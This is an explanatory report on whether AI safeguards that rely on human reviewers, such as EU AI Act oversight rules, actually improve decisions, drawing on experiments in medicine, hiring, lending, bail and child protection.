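# Which Proposed AI Safeguards Have Been Tested on Human Behavior

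## What AI safeguards assume about people

An AI safeguard is a rule or design feature meant to prevent harm from an AI system. Some safeguards, such as filtering training data or blocking certain outputs, require action only from the developer. Many others work only if other people behave in a particular way. A law may require a person to check an algorithm's recommendation before a bank acts on it, a chatbot to identify itself as a machine, or a synthetic image to carry a label. The checker then has to catch errors, the user has to take the notice into account, and the viewer has to read the label and treat the image with more caution. Researchers can test whether people do these things.

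### From rule to outcome

Safeguards that depend on people work in steps. The firm running the system complies with the rule. The person the rule is meant to help or warn then notices the safeguard, understands it and acts differently, which reduces harm.

In a hypothetical case, a bank uses an AI score to recommend approving or refusing loans, and the law requires a loan officer to review each recommendation. Out of 1,000 applications, the score gets 100 wrong. The bank complies with the law by assigning an officer to every file. The officer looks at the score and the reasons listed beside it, can explain to an inspector what the score measures and where it tends to fail, and overrides the recommendation in 60 cases. An inspector who checked compliance, attention, understanding or the number of overrides would pass the bank on each.

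Suppose, though, that the recommendation was wrong in only 20 of those 60 cases. In the other 40 the officer turned a right decision into a wrong one. The bank now makes 100 − 20 + 40 = 120 wrong decisions, where the score alone would have made 100. The officer need not be careless for this to happen. One override in three hit a real error, against one in ten if the officer had picked files at random. With a yes-or-no decision, overrides reduce the number of errors only when more than half of them fall on wrong recommendations, and against a fairly accurate score that is a demanding standard. (The count treats all errors as equally bad. If wrongly refusing a loan does more damage than wrongly granting one, the balance can shift.)

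Safeguards in actual use have failed at earlier points. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), published by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, describes several cases. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories of support. Its advisers had the authority to change the result, but heavy workloads, insufficient training and unclear guidelines kept them from using it effectively, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. Australia's Robodebt scheme sent debt notices to welfare recipients based on automated income matching. Many employees passed the notices on without proper review because their targets rewarded volume. Both agencies had people assigned to review the results, so a check of formal compliance would have found few problems.

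People can also fail to pay attention, which is harder to notice. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) asked online participants to predict whether university students would graduate or drop out. Participants made a first choice, saw an AI suggestion, in most groups with an explanation, and then made a final choice. The researchers hid an instruction to pick the incorrect option in one explanation. Of the participants who had passed an ordinary attention test, 87% missed it. In 44.8% of all cases, people spent less than five seconds on the AI's explanation. The researchers concede that they hid the instruction too well. They had also placed it in the easiest task, where the AI agreed with everyone's first choice.

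The same participants nonetheless improved, from 65.5% correct before they saw the suggestion to 72.3% after. Those who decided in under two seconds did no worse than those who took longer. So a safeguard may still help when one of its assumptions about people is wrong, since people may gain from a suggestion without reading the reasons for it. But the researchers had set the AI's accuracy at 73%, so people with the AI did about as well as the AI would have done alone. That is a poor result if they were there to catch its mistakes.

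### What studies measure

Studies of safeguards report four kinds of outcome, and mistaking one for another causes much confusion. Perception is what people think of a system or notice, such as whether they trust it or find it clear. Stated intention is what they say they would do, and behavior is what they actually do. Real-world harm is the damage to someone that results, such as a creditworthy applicant not getting a loan.

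People's stated attitudes can differ from their behavior. *Interactive AI and Human Behavior* (Pi, Turkay and Bogiatzis-Gibbons, 2025) describes the "privacy paradox", in which people express serious concern about their personal data but give it away for convenience or because they underestimate the long-term risk. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) gives more direct evidence. Participants judged from pictures of meals whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients, with advice from a simulated AI that was wrong a quarter of the time. For half of the pictures, the AI listed the ingredients it had recognized; for the other half, it showed similar plates. Participants trusted and preferred the ingredient lists but recognized the AI's errors better with the similar plates, so a designer who relied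 on the questionnaire would have chosen the worse safeguard.

Buçinca and colleagues also ran a version in which participants only had to predict the AI's decision, a common shortcut in this research. In that version, people preferred the similar plates instead. People have to pay attention to the AI to predict its decision, but they can ignore it when making their own.

A study's design limits which outcomes it can measure. In a hypothetical scenario study, researchers describe a situation and ask people what they would think or do. Such studies are cheap and can cover events too rare or dangerous to stage. But they measure only perceptions and intentions, so they cannot show how people actually behave, such as how a tired loan officer handles the fortieth file of the day.

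An online experiment with a real task gives participants work that has a checkable answer, so researchers can count errors, including ones they planted. The experiments with student records and with meals are examples. They measure behavior, and when researchers assign people to conditions at random, they can also show what caused it. But the sessions are short, the stakes are low, and the participants are seldom the professionals a rule is meant for. Spillner and colleagues raise the possibility that paid online panels are unsuitable for this kind of study, although their participants solved the task about as well as people who had come to the laboratory.

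Field experiments randomly assign people within a working institution. For example, a bank might give a new review screen to a randomly chosen half of its loan officers and track the actual loans. These experiments provide the best evidence on behavior, and with enough follow-up they can also measure harm. However, they require a willing institution, and the results apply mainly to that institution. Some harms also stay hidden, because a bank never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. Governments have experience with such trials. Pi and colleagues describe how the United Kingdom's Behavioural Insights Team, founded in 2010, tests policies in randomized trials before wider use.

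When a law takes effect on the same day for everyone it covers, researchers cannot randomly assign who is subject to it, so they compare decisions made before and after. These decisions have real stakes and the samples are often large, but other things also change in the meantime. For example, if interest rates fall in the month the rule begins, a bank may refuse fewer loans for reasons unrelated to the rule. Comparing the bank with similar banks that the rule does not cover helps, provided that refusals in both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend.

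All of these designs have difficulty with slow effects. Pi and colleagues argue that surveys, interviews and randomized trials fall short for AI systems that remember their users and adapt to them, because the risks build up gradually through sustained use. Their argument is informed opinion from a workshop of 13 specialists rather than a measurement, but a one-hour experiment cannot detect a harm that takes a year to develop.

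### Reading the results

A control group goes through the same study without the safeguard, which shows what would have happened anyway. Suppose the invented bank adds a warning that the score is less reliable for self-employed applicants, and shows it to a randomly chosen half of its officers. The other officers are the control group.

An effect size measures how large a difference is. The most common one, d, is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual results spread around the average. If warned officers spend an average of 50 seconds on a file, the control group spends 40, and the standard deviation is 20 seconds, then d = (50 − 40) / 20 = 0.5. By convention, researchers call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. A large effect isn't necessarily morally important. For example, a warning could have a large effect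 on reading time but none on wrongful refusals.

A confidence interval shows how precisely a study has estimated a number. If researchers repeated a study many times and computed a 95% interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true value. Spillner and colleagues report that final decisions took 13.2 seconds on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 12.2 to 14.1. That interval applies only to the average. Individual decisions varied far more, and half took less than 5.9 seconds. The interval is probably somewhat too narrow, because each person made 15 decisions and one person's decisions tend to be similar.

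People most often misread results that show "no significant effect". Say the bank's control group catches 20% of the wrong recommendations and the warned officers catch 24%, with a 95% interval for the difference of −3 to +11 percentage points. The difference is not statistically significant because the interval includes zero. But the data are consistent both with a warning that has no effect and with one that raises detection by half, so it would be a mistake to conclude that the warning does nothing.

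To show that an effect is negligible, researchers need an equivalence test. They choose in advance the smallest effect that would matter, say 5 points, and then test two claims: that the true effect is +5 or more, and that it is −5 or less. If they can reject both, they conclude that any effect is smaller than 5 points in either direction. At the usual 5% level, this means checking whether a 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −5 and +5. The bank's trial would fail this test as well, so it shows neither that the warning works nor that it doesn't. The bank needs more data.

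### Green's survey of oversight policies

Legislators have seldom asked for such evidence. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examined 41 policy documents from around the world that call for a person to oversee government algorithms. Twenty-three were proposed or enacted laws, eight were official guidance, and ten concerned contested American risk-scoring tools in criminal justice and child welfare. Green found the documents through searches, academic literature and news coverage, so they are not a representative sample.

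Twenty of the documents restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, on the model of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. Fourteen stress that officials keep the discretion to depart from the algorithm. Seven call for "meaningful" human input, but none defines the term precisely. According to Green, all of the documents rest on an "uninterrogated assumption" that people can oversee algorithms effectively. They rarely cite evidence that oversight protects anyone, and those that discuss the evidence mostly express doubts.

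Green makes two arguments against the policies. The first is that people cannot provide the oversight the policies require. A ban on "solely" automated decisions changes nothing where an official already signs off, and elsewhere an agency can comply by having someone approve the algorithm's decisions without really reviewing them. Discretion helps only if officials know when to use it, and Green reads the research as showing that they typically override the algorithm in the wrong cases, as the invented loan officer does. The second argument is political. A promise of human review makes a flawed algorithm easier to adopt and shifts blame for errors from the agency's leaders to front-line staff. Austria's employment service, for example, praised its algorithm for precision but called it only a "second opinion" when critics objected.

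The survey of documents supports the complaint about missing evidence well. The much broader claim that people cannot oversee algorithms depends on the experiments. Green doubts that better design could remove the problem but leaves open how much it could help. A defender of human review might answer that it serves dignity, or gives the affected person somebody to talk to, whatever its effect on error rates. Those are fair reasons to want it, but they differ from the protection against mistakes and bias that these policies promise.

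Green proposes reversing the burden of proof. An agency would have to justify an algorithm in writing, with evidence that the planned human oversight works, and the public would have to review and approve that justification before the agency could use the algorithm. In 2025 the EDPS moved closer to this position. It listed twelve over-optimistic assumptions about automated decisions and their overseers. It considers oversight effective only when it tangibly improves outcomes, so by its definition the invented bank has no effective oversight.

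### When the European rules apply

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, is the largest body of law that depends on such assumptions. Its duties take effect in stages, and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* changed the schedule in July 2026. The dates below follow that regulation's text and match the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

| Duty | Applies from |
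|---|---|
| Telling people that they are dealing with an AI system | 2 August 2026 |
| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content, for systems new to the market | 2 August 2026 |
| The same marking, for systems on the market before 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, including human oversight | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

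The law firm Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that the disclosure duty covers chatbots of every risk class, unless the context makes it obvious that the user is dealing with an AI. "Stand-alone high-risk" refers to a list of sensitive uses in the Act's third annex. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), these include employment, education, law enforcement and credit assessment. A real counterpart of the invented loan officer therefore falls under the December 2027 date.

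The lawmakers postponed the high-risk duties because technical standards were late, national authorities were not yet in place, and keeping the original date of August 2026 would have raised costs. They did not cite doubts about whether human reviewers catch errors. They also left a large exemption for existing systems. A bank can keep using a scoring system that was on the market before December 2027 without being subject to the new rules, unless the system's design changes significantly. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030.

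## Whether human reviewers catch wrong recommendations

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, as consolidated on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Providers must enable overseers to understand what the system can and cannot do, monitor it for malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, override that output and stop the system. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to favor automated advice over contrary information or one's own judgment. If a system identifies people remotely from biometric data such as faces, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can lift this last requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

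These requirements concern what an overseer can do, and none sets a minimum for how many errors the overseer must catch. But the article's stated aim is to prevent or minimize risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, which depends on how overseers use these abilities. The legal analysis *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticizes the clause on automation bias for putting the duty on providers, even though the bias also depends on the system's design and the setting in which people use it.

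### When review improves accuracy

Suppose an AI is right with probability p. When it is wrong, the reviewer corrects the answer in a share h of cases. When it is right, the reviewer spoils the answer in a share f of cases. The final answer is then right in two situations: the AI was right and the reviewer left it alone, which happens with probability p(1 − f), or the AI was wrong and the reviewer fixed it, which happens with probability (1 − p)h. Adding the two gives

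joint accuracy = p(1 − f) + (1 − p)h

If an AI is right 90% of the time, and a reviewer fixes half of its errors but makes 10% of its correct outputs wrong, their joint accuracy is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 86%, four points lower than the AI's alone. If the reviewer makes only 5% of the correct outputs wrong, joint accuracy is 90.5%, half a point higher than without review.

Review improves accuracy when (1 − p)h is greater than pf, or equivalently, when h/f is greater than p/(1 − p). If the AI is right 90% of the time, the reviewer must fix errors at more than nine times the rate of spoiling correct outputs. If the AI is right 99% of the time, the ratio must be more than 99. The threshold rises because a more accurate AI leaves fewer errors to fix and more correct outputs to spoil. The invented loan officer fixed 20 of 100 errors and spoiled 40 of 900 correct recommendations, a ratio of 4.5,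 which is half the threshold of nine.

If fixing an AI error is worth c times as much as avoiding a spoiled output, the required ratio falls to p/(1 − p) divided by c. At 90% accuracy and c = 3, a ratio of three is enough.

The same arithmetic applies to the rule of two for biometric matches. Suppose two reviewers work independently, each with h = 0.5 and f = 0.05, and either can block a match. Out of 1,000 outputs, the second reviewer blocks another 25 wrong ones and about 43 more correct ones, so joint accuracy falls from 90.5% to 88.7%. The second reviewer is worth having only if a wrongful identification is at least 1.7 times as bad as a missed one. Most people would probably agree that it is when the match leads to an arrest, but perhaps not when it opens a gate at an office building.

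### Discriminatory advice in hiring and lending

To measure h and f, researchers need to know which recommendations are wrong. When they study discrimination, one of the harms Article 14 is meant to prevent, they can build it into the AI themselves. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre did this in an experiment with 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*).

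The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public as applicants. The applicants added up numbers for five minutes, as a stand-in for job performance. They also received money to invest and chose how much of the proceeds to send back, as a stand-in for repaying a loan. Each professional then saw 12 pairs of applicants and picked one from each pair to hire or lend to. The professionals' pay depended on the performance of one applicant they had chosen.

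A third of the professionals decided without AI. Another third saw grades from a "fair" AI, which the researchers had trained without data on gender or nationality. The rest saw grades from a "generic" AI that used both and strongly favored men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told the professionals which kind of AI they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. These reviewers therefore knew about a specific defect in their system, which is more than Article 14 requires.

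The professionals followed the two AIs equally often, but not very closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points above the other, they picked that applicant only about 55% of the time. The generic AI still changed the outcome. Professionals who decided alone favored women over men. With the fair AI that preference disappeared, and with the generic AI they discriminated against women. Professionals who decided alone also favored Germans over Italians. The fair AI did not reduce that bias, and with the generic AI they still discriminated against Italians. Weak reliance can have such effects because the AI's grades pushed decisions in the same direction in one pair after another.

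Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, a tendency to reject automated advice, and that they overrode the fair AI to suit their own preferences. Their data support the first conclusion better than the second. The professionals' stated preferences influenced their choices as much with either AI as without one.

The payment scheme affects how to interpret the result, because most participants would have earned significantly more by following the AI every time. The generic AI was also more accurate than the fair one, at about 91% against about 85% in the researchers' checks, so reviewers paid for results had a reason to accept its advice. Real employers create similar incentives. In follow-up interviews, 13 of the professionals said they saw their role as representing their employer's perspective, and they asked for clearer guidance on when to override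 the AI.

The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's own summary, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. The experiment supports this conclusion for reviewers who were warned but not told how to respond. Because the AI never decided alone, the results don't show how much of its bias the professionals removed. They followed its recommendations only loosely, so they may have removed much of it.

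### Planted errors in medicine

In medicine, researchers can plant an error in a case whose diagnosis they already know. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an early and much-cited experiment from 2023, in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had prepared them. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

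| Readers | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong | Joint accuracy at p = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

The last column applies the formula to the 40 later cases, in which 70% of the suggestions were right. Accepting every suggestion would have given 70% accuracy, higher than two of the three groups achieved. Experience more than doubled the share of errors that readers fixed, from 20% to 46%, but it barely affected the share of correct suggestions that they replaced with wrong answers. At those rates, even the very experienced readers would be less accurate than the AI alone if it were right more than about 72% of the time.

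The rates would probably change with a better AI. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites earlier research in which people made significantly more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Experiments that plant errors in a third or a half of the cases may therefore overstate how watchful reviewers would be with a system that seldom fails.

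Wrong advice can also mislead reviewers when it comes from people. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice, but some of it was labeled as coming from AI. Wrong advice made clinicians significantly less accurate whether or not it had the AI label.

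*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. Three physicians who did not know which group each participant was in scored the answers for the diagnoses considered, the evidence cited and the next steps proposed.

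Physicians given unaltered advice scored 84.9% on average, and those given advice with planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physician's first choice of diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. These averages cover all six cases, including three in which both groups saw the same advice. If the harm was confined to the three altered cases, the difference there was about 28 points. Only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT at all, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research.

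The trial cannot show whether the training helped, because every participant had taken the course. Untrained physicians might have lost the same 14 points, or more. The trial does show that 20 hours of training did not fully protect these physicians from wrong recommendations. The trial also had no group working without AI, so it cannot show whether bad advice is worse than none.

The pathology study *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) compared specialists' judgments with and without a real AI that made real mistakes. Twenty-eight specialists, 25 of them pathologists, estimated what percentage of the cells in an image were tumor cells. They judged 20 images alone and, after a two-week break, judged them again with the AI's prediction on the screen. The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it correctly placed the image above or below 25%, the minimum for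 a certain kind of DNA test.

Rosbach and colleagues put the rate of automation bias at about 7%. In 38 of 560 assisted assessments, a specialist who had been right alone switched to a wrong answer that the AI had suggested. The 560 include every case in which the AI was right and every case in which the specialist had been wrong from the start, so the share of the AI's errors that led a specialist to abandon a right answer must have been higher than 7%.

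In another 29 assessments, the AI's correct prediction led a specialist to abandon a wrong answer. Specialists therefore lost nine more correct answers than they gained by switching to the AI's side of the 25% line. Their estimates were still closer to the truth on average with the AI, and the typical error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points when there was no time limit. Both can be true because a small shift in an estimate near 25% is enough to turn a right answer into a wrong one. Such shifts might have produced some of the 38 harmful switches even without the AI, since people who estimate the same image twice rarely give the same number, and no group did the second round unaided.

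Half of the images in each round came with a ten-second countdown. The specialists made 19 harmful switches with the countdown and 19 without it, but the resulting estimates were off by an average of 27.8 points with the countdown, compared with 19.4 without it. More experienced specialists relied on the AI less.

### Whether reviewers had reason to check

Much of the remaining evidence comes from people who do small paid tasks online. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these experiments, in which 2,784 people in the United States were asked to check figures on greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. A line above each table gave a value "according to the AI", and participants marked the value correct or incorrect. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science on advanced AI,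 cites the experiment as evidence of automation bias.

People caught some kinds of planted errors much more often than others. They caught 82% of the wrong digits and about 77% of the values taken from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions, but only 31% of the errors that required applying the definitions in the instructions. In one table, the AI's value was correct, but recognizing this required knowledge of accounting rules, and only 21% of people accepted it. In both situations people lacked the knowledge to judge the answer, and paying more attention would not have given it to them.

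Beck and colleagues also randomly assigned half of the participants to enter the right value whenever they marked the AI's value as wrong. This extra work made them object less often, so they missed more errors but also wrongly rejected fewer correct values. Accuracy was 68% with the requirement and 66% without it, and the difference disappeared in a fuller statistical model. Reviewing procedures that make overrides laborious, as many office systems do, may therefore reduce both h and f. Whether that helps depends on p. In this experiment, the AI was right in only three of the seven tables that counted, so participants had a lot to gain from objecting.

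Two other changes made no meaningful difference: whether the first three suggestions were all correct or all incorrect, and whether participants could earn a £0.75 bonus for being in the most accurate tenth. People who had expressed skepticism about AI in a survey a week earlier missed fewer errors and were more accurate overall, although they also changed more correct values to incorrect ones. Beck and colleagues did not assign these attitudes, so something else about skeptical people could explain the difference.

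One objection to such experiments is that online workers have little reason to check the recommendations. They earn more by finishing quickly, and nobody suffers if an emissions figure is wrong. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) provides some support for this objection. Nine of the studies it collected found automation bias and four did not. Five of the nine recruited workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk for tasks in which they had no stake, such as guessing whether a criminal would reoffend. Another three tested experts on tasks from their own work and found much weaker evidence of the bias. The four studies that found no bias also tested experts on familiar tasks.

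The pattern is suggestive, but it comes from sorting a small number of studies by their conclusions, not from comparing effect sizes. The studies with online workers also tended to involve predictions about the future, which are harder to check, so the kind of task may explain some of the difference. The medical experiments count against the strong form of the objection. Wrong advice made radiologists rating mammograms and physicians diagnosing written cases much less accurate, even though these tasks were close to their daily work. But no patient's health was at stake, and none of these experiments followed real decisions, unlike studies in courts and child protection.

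Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets from West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants identified a target in a military scenario, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The cadets were less prone to automation bias. That fits the idea that training and a personal stake make people more careful. But cadets differ from civilians in many ways besides their training, and Kahn and colleagues say that they cannot prove the training was responsible.

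### Reviewers who reject good advice

Reviewers can also lower accuracy by overriding an AI that is right, so it matters how people and AI do together across all cases. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment had measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The effect size for that second comparison was −0.23, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07, which is small by convention. (They used Hedges' g, a version of d corrected for small samples.)

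The average combines two opposite results. The combination beat both people and the AI when people were better than the AI, but when the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's own. Losses also appeared in decision tasks, while combinations did significantly better in tasks where participants created something, such as a text. Legally required review nearly always concerns decisions, and a bank or agency usually buys an AI because it expects the system to outperform its staff. If that expectation is right, most legally required review falls in the group where adding a person reduced accuracy.

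The experiments predate today's AI models, but a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies reached a similar conclusion. Medical Economics, a trade publication for physicians, reports that the review found teams of physicians and AI did no better than the AI alone. It also reports that highly trained experts, the group that Ziadeh and Knoche found less prone to automation bias, have the strongest tendency to override algorithmic advice. Expertise may make people less likely to accept wrong recommendations but more likely to reject correct ones.

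Physicians can gain little from a language model even when it outperforms them. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, in which 50 American physicians diagnosed written cases using either ordinary reference sources alone or those sources and a language model. The median score was 74% without the model and 76% with it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. The trial doesn't show why the physicians with the model gained so little, though some may have asked it poor questions.

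Article 14 mentions automation bias but not the opposite error, overriding the AI when it is right. A reviewer who heeds the warning will probably override more often, and so fix more errors but also spoil more correct outputs. Overriding more often worked for the skeptics in the annotation experiment, where more than half of the AI's values were wrong. But if the AI is right nine times out of ten, a reviewer who spoils an additional 1% of the correct outputs has to fix at least an additional 9% of the wrong ones, or the warning makes the final decisions less accurate.

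## Human discretion over risk scores in courts and child protection

The strongest field evidence on keeping a person in charge comes from studies of judges and child-protection workers, who make real decisions, often with a statistical risk score that they are free to ignore. Unlike in experiments with planted errors, researchers seldom know which of these decisions were right, because the decision determines which outcomes they can observe.

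### Outcomes that the decision hides

When a judge releases an arrested man before trial, the court later learns whether he missed a hearing or committed a new crime. If the judge jails him instead, nobody finds out what he would have done at home. Court records therefore show how often judges release people who reoffend, but not how often they jail people who would have caused no trouble. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. Child-protection agencies face a version of it, since nobody learns what would have happened to an investigated family if the agency had stayed away.

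Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges in a large mid-Atlantic city who can override a bail algorithm. Researchers can't observe how the defendants whom the judges detained would have behaved if released. Depending on what one assumes about those defendants, the share of judges who do worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%. Researchers need some form of random assignment to narrow that range.

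### One judge, with and without a score

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, used a randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. At a first hearing, the judge either releases an arrested person on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or imposes cash bail. In a random half of cases, the judge received the Public Safety Assessment, which uses age and criminal history to score the person's risk of missing court, committing a new crime or committing a new violent crime. A fixed formula turns these scores into a recommendation of signature bond or cash bail.

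The judge can err by releasing someone who then reoffends or by imposing cash bail on someone who would not have reoffended. Only the first error shows up in the records. Random assignment lets researchers measure how the score changes the number of unrecorded errors, but not their total number.

In an invented example, the judge decides 1,000 cases with the score and 1,000 without it. Because chance alone divided the cases, both groups contain about the same number of people who would stay out of trouble if released. The judge releases 600 of these people without the score and 610 with it. The score has therefore spared ten people an unnecessary cash bail, however many others still received one. If the number of people who reoffend after release also falls, from 100 to 80, the total number of errors falls by 30:

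change in errors = change in (released and reoffended) − change in (released and did not reoffend) = (80 − 100) − (610 − 600) = −30

This works only if the score affects what people do solely through the judge's decision, so the arrested person must not learn about the score. The judge's experience with scored cases must also not influence decisions in unscored ones. Ben-Michael and colleagues used only first arrests to make that assumption more plausible.

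The score never decided a case alone, but the researchers could calculate its recommendation for every case. According to an earlier version of the paper (Ben-Michael et al., 2024), the judge decided 943 cases without seeing the score, and 284 of those decisions differed from its recommendation. In 195 of the 284, the judge released someone for whom the formula recommended cash bail, so the outcome is on record. In the other 89, the judge imposed cash bail where the formula recommended release, so it is unknown what would have happened if the judge had released them instead. Assuming the best and then the worst about these 89 people gives a range for how much better or worse the score alone would have done than the judge. The full method narrows this range by also using data from the other half of the trial.

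Seeing the score increased how often the judge agreed with its recommendation from about 70% of cases to about 76%. It did not significantly change how often the judge was wrong, as measured by new criminal activity. Ben-Michael and colleagues describe the estimates as relatively precise.

Following the score alone would have led to substantially more unnecessary cash bail than the judge imposed. The judge's decisions were better than the score's if an unnecessary cash bail is considered at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by a new crime. If the new crime is considered worse, the data do not clearly show which was better. The score alone was not clearly better at any weighting the researchers tried. They also had Llama 3, an older language model, decide from the same information, and it too was harsher than the judge.

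The trial covered a single judge, as Grimon and Mills (2026) point out in *Better Together?*, their study of a similar tool in child protection. The 1,891 cases may be enough to learn a good deal about that judge, but they can't show how much judges differ. The data are also interim, covering about 40% of the enrolled cases, and Ben-Michael and colleagues present the results as an illustration of their method.

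### Judges who override a bail algorithm

Angelova and colleagues studied many judges in a city where an algorithm recommends whether to release or detain each defendant. Judges often depart from the recommendation. They might want to release more or fewer people than the algorithm would, or they might disagree with it about who is risky. To isolate the second reason, the researchers held the release rate constant. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they compared misconduct among those defendants with the misconduct that would have occurred if the court had released the 80% with the lowest risk scores. They counted missed court dates and new arrests as misconduct.

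That comparison requires knowing how some of the people the judge detained would have behaved if released. Cases reach judges nearly at random, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. Lenient judges release more of them, which shows how some of the people a strict judge would have detained behave after release. The researchers extrapolated from this pattern to estimate what would happen if a judge released everyone below a given risk score. The result depends on that extrapolation, but several ways of doing it gave similar answers.

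At the judges' own release rates, their overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% did no better than random choice.

The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the weaker ones, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. The two groups had similar years of experience, but far fewer of the better judges had worked in law enforcement. They seem to differ mainly in how they used information the algorithm lacks. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, and they detained more low-risk people after hearing a case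 in which a different defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offense while on release.

The law in that city allows judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, and the results were similar across types of misconduct and groups of defendants. Both facts weigh against the objection that the judges may have been pursuing goals other than preventing misconduct.

These findings seem to conflict with those from Dane County, where the judge did better than the score by some measures. The cutoff may partly explain the difference. The Dane County formula recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, while the judge imposed it in about 25%. A judge can be worse than a score at ranking people by risk and still impose unnecessary cash bail less often than a formula with such a strict cutoff. Angelova and colleagues removed the effect of the cutoff by holding the release rate constant. The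 Dane County judge may also resemble the best 10% of judges in the other city.

### Two trials in child protection

Grimon and Mills tested a risk score in a large Colorado county, where teams of about five social workers decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. The score runs from 1 to 20 and predicts whether the agency will place a child in foster care within two years. It uses past records but not the new allegation. The team heard each allegation, usually looked up the score, and then discussed the case until everyone agreed. Teams could ignore the score without professional consequences, but they wrote it down in at least 73% of the cases in which they could see it.

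The trial covered 4,681 children on 2,832 referrals and ran for 17 months from November 2020. The researchers randomized by household, so a family that was reported again kept its assignment. They measured harm with statewide hospital records, which do not depend on what the agency chose to investigate.

Hospital admissions for injuries fell by 21%, from 0.17 per child to about 0.13 (p = 0.068). A tool with no effect would produce a difference at least this large in about 7% of such trials. In a January 2025 version of the paper, Grimon and Mills (2025) had reported a fall of 29%. An index combining six kinds of hospital visits linked to maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). The researchers had registered the six measures in advance, but not a way to combine them, so that p-value deserves some caution. Visits of all six kinds did fall, though. For 11% of the children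 assigned to the tool, workers tried to see the score but could not because of a temporary outage. Those children fared about the same as the control group.

The teams seem to have achieved this by choosing better among children with similar scores. They investigated about 30% of referrals with or without the tool, and having it did not lead them to investigate high-scoring children more often. When teams had the tool, investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited, compared with 6% otherwise, and the meeting notes mentioned siblings, custody and changes in the family's situation more often. Nearly all the benefit came in complicated cases, such as those where the notes expressed uncertainty. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved workers the effort of piecing together a family's history and left them more attention for the new allegation.

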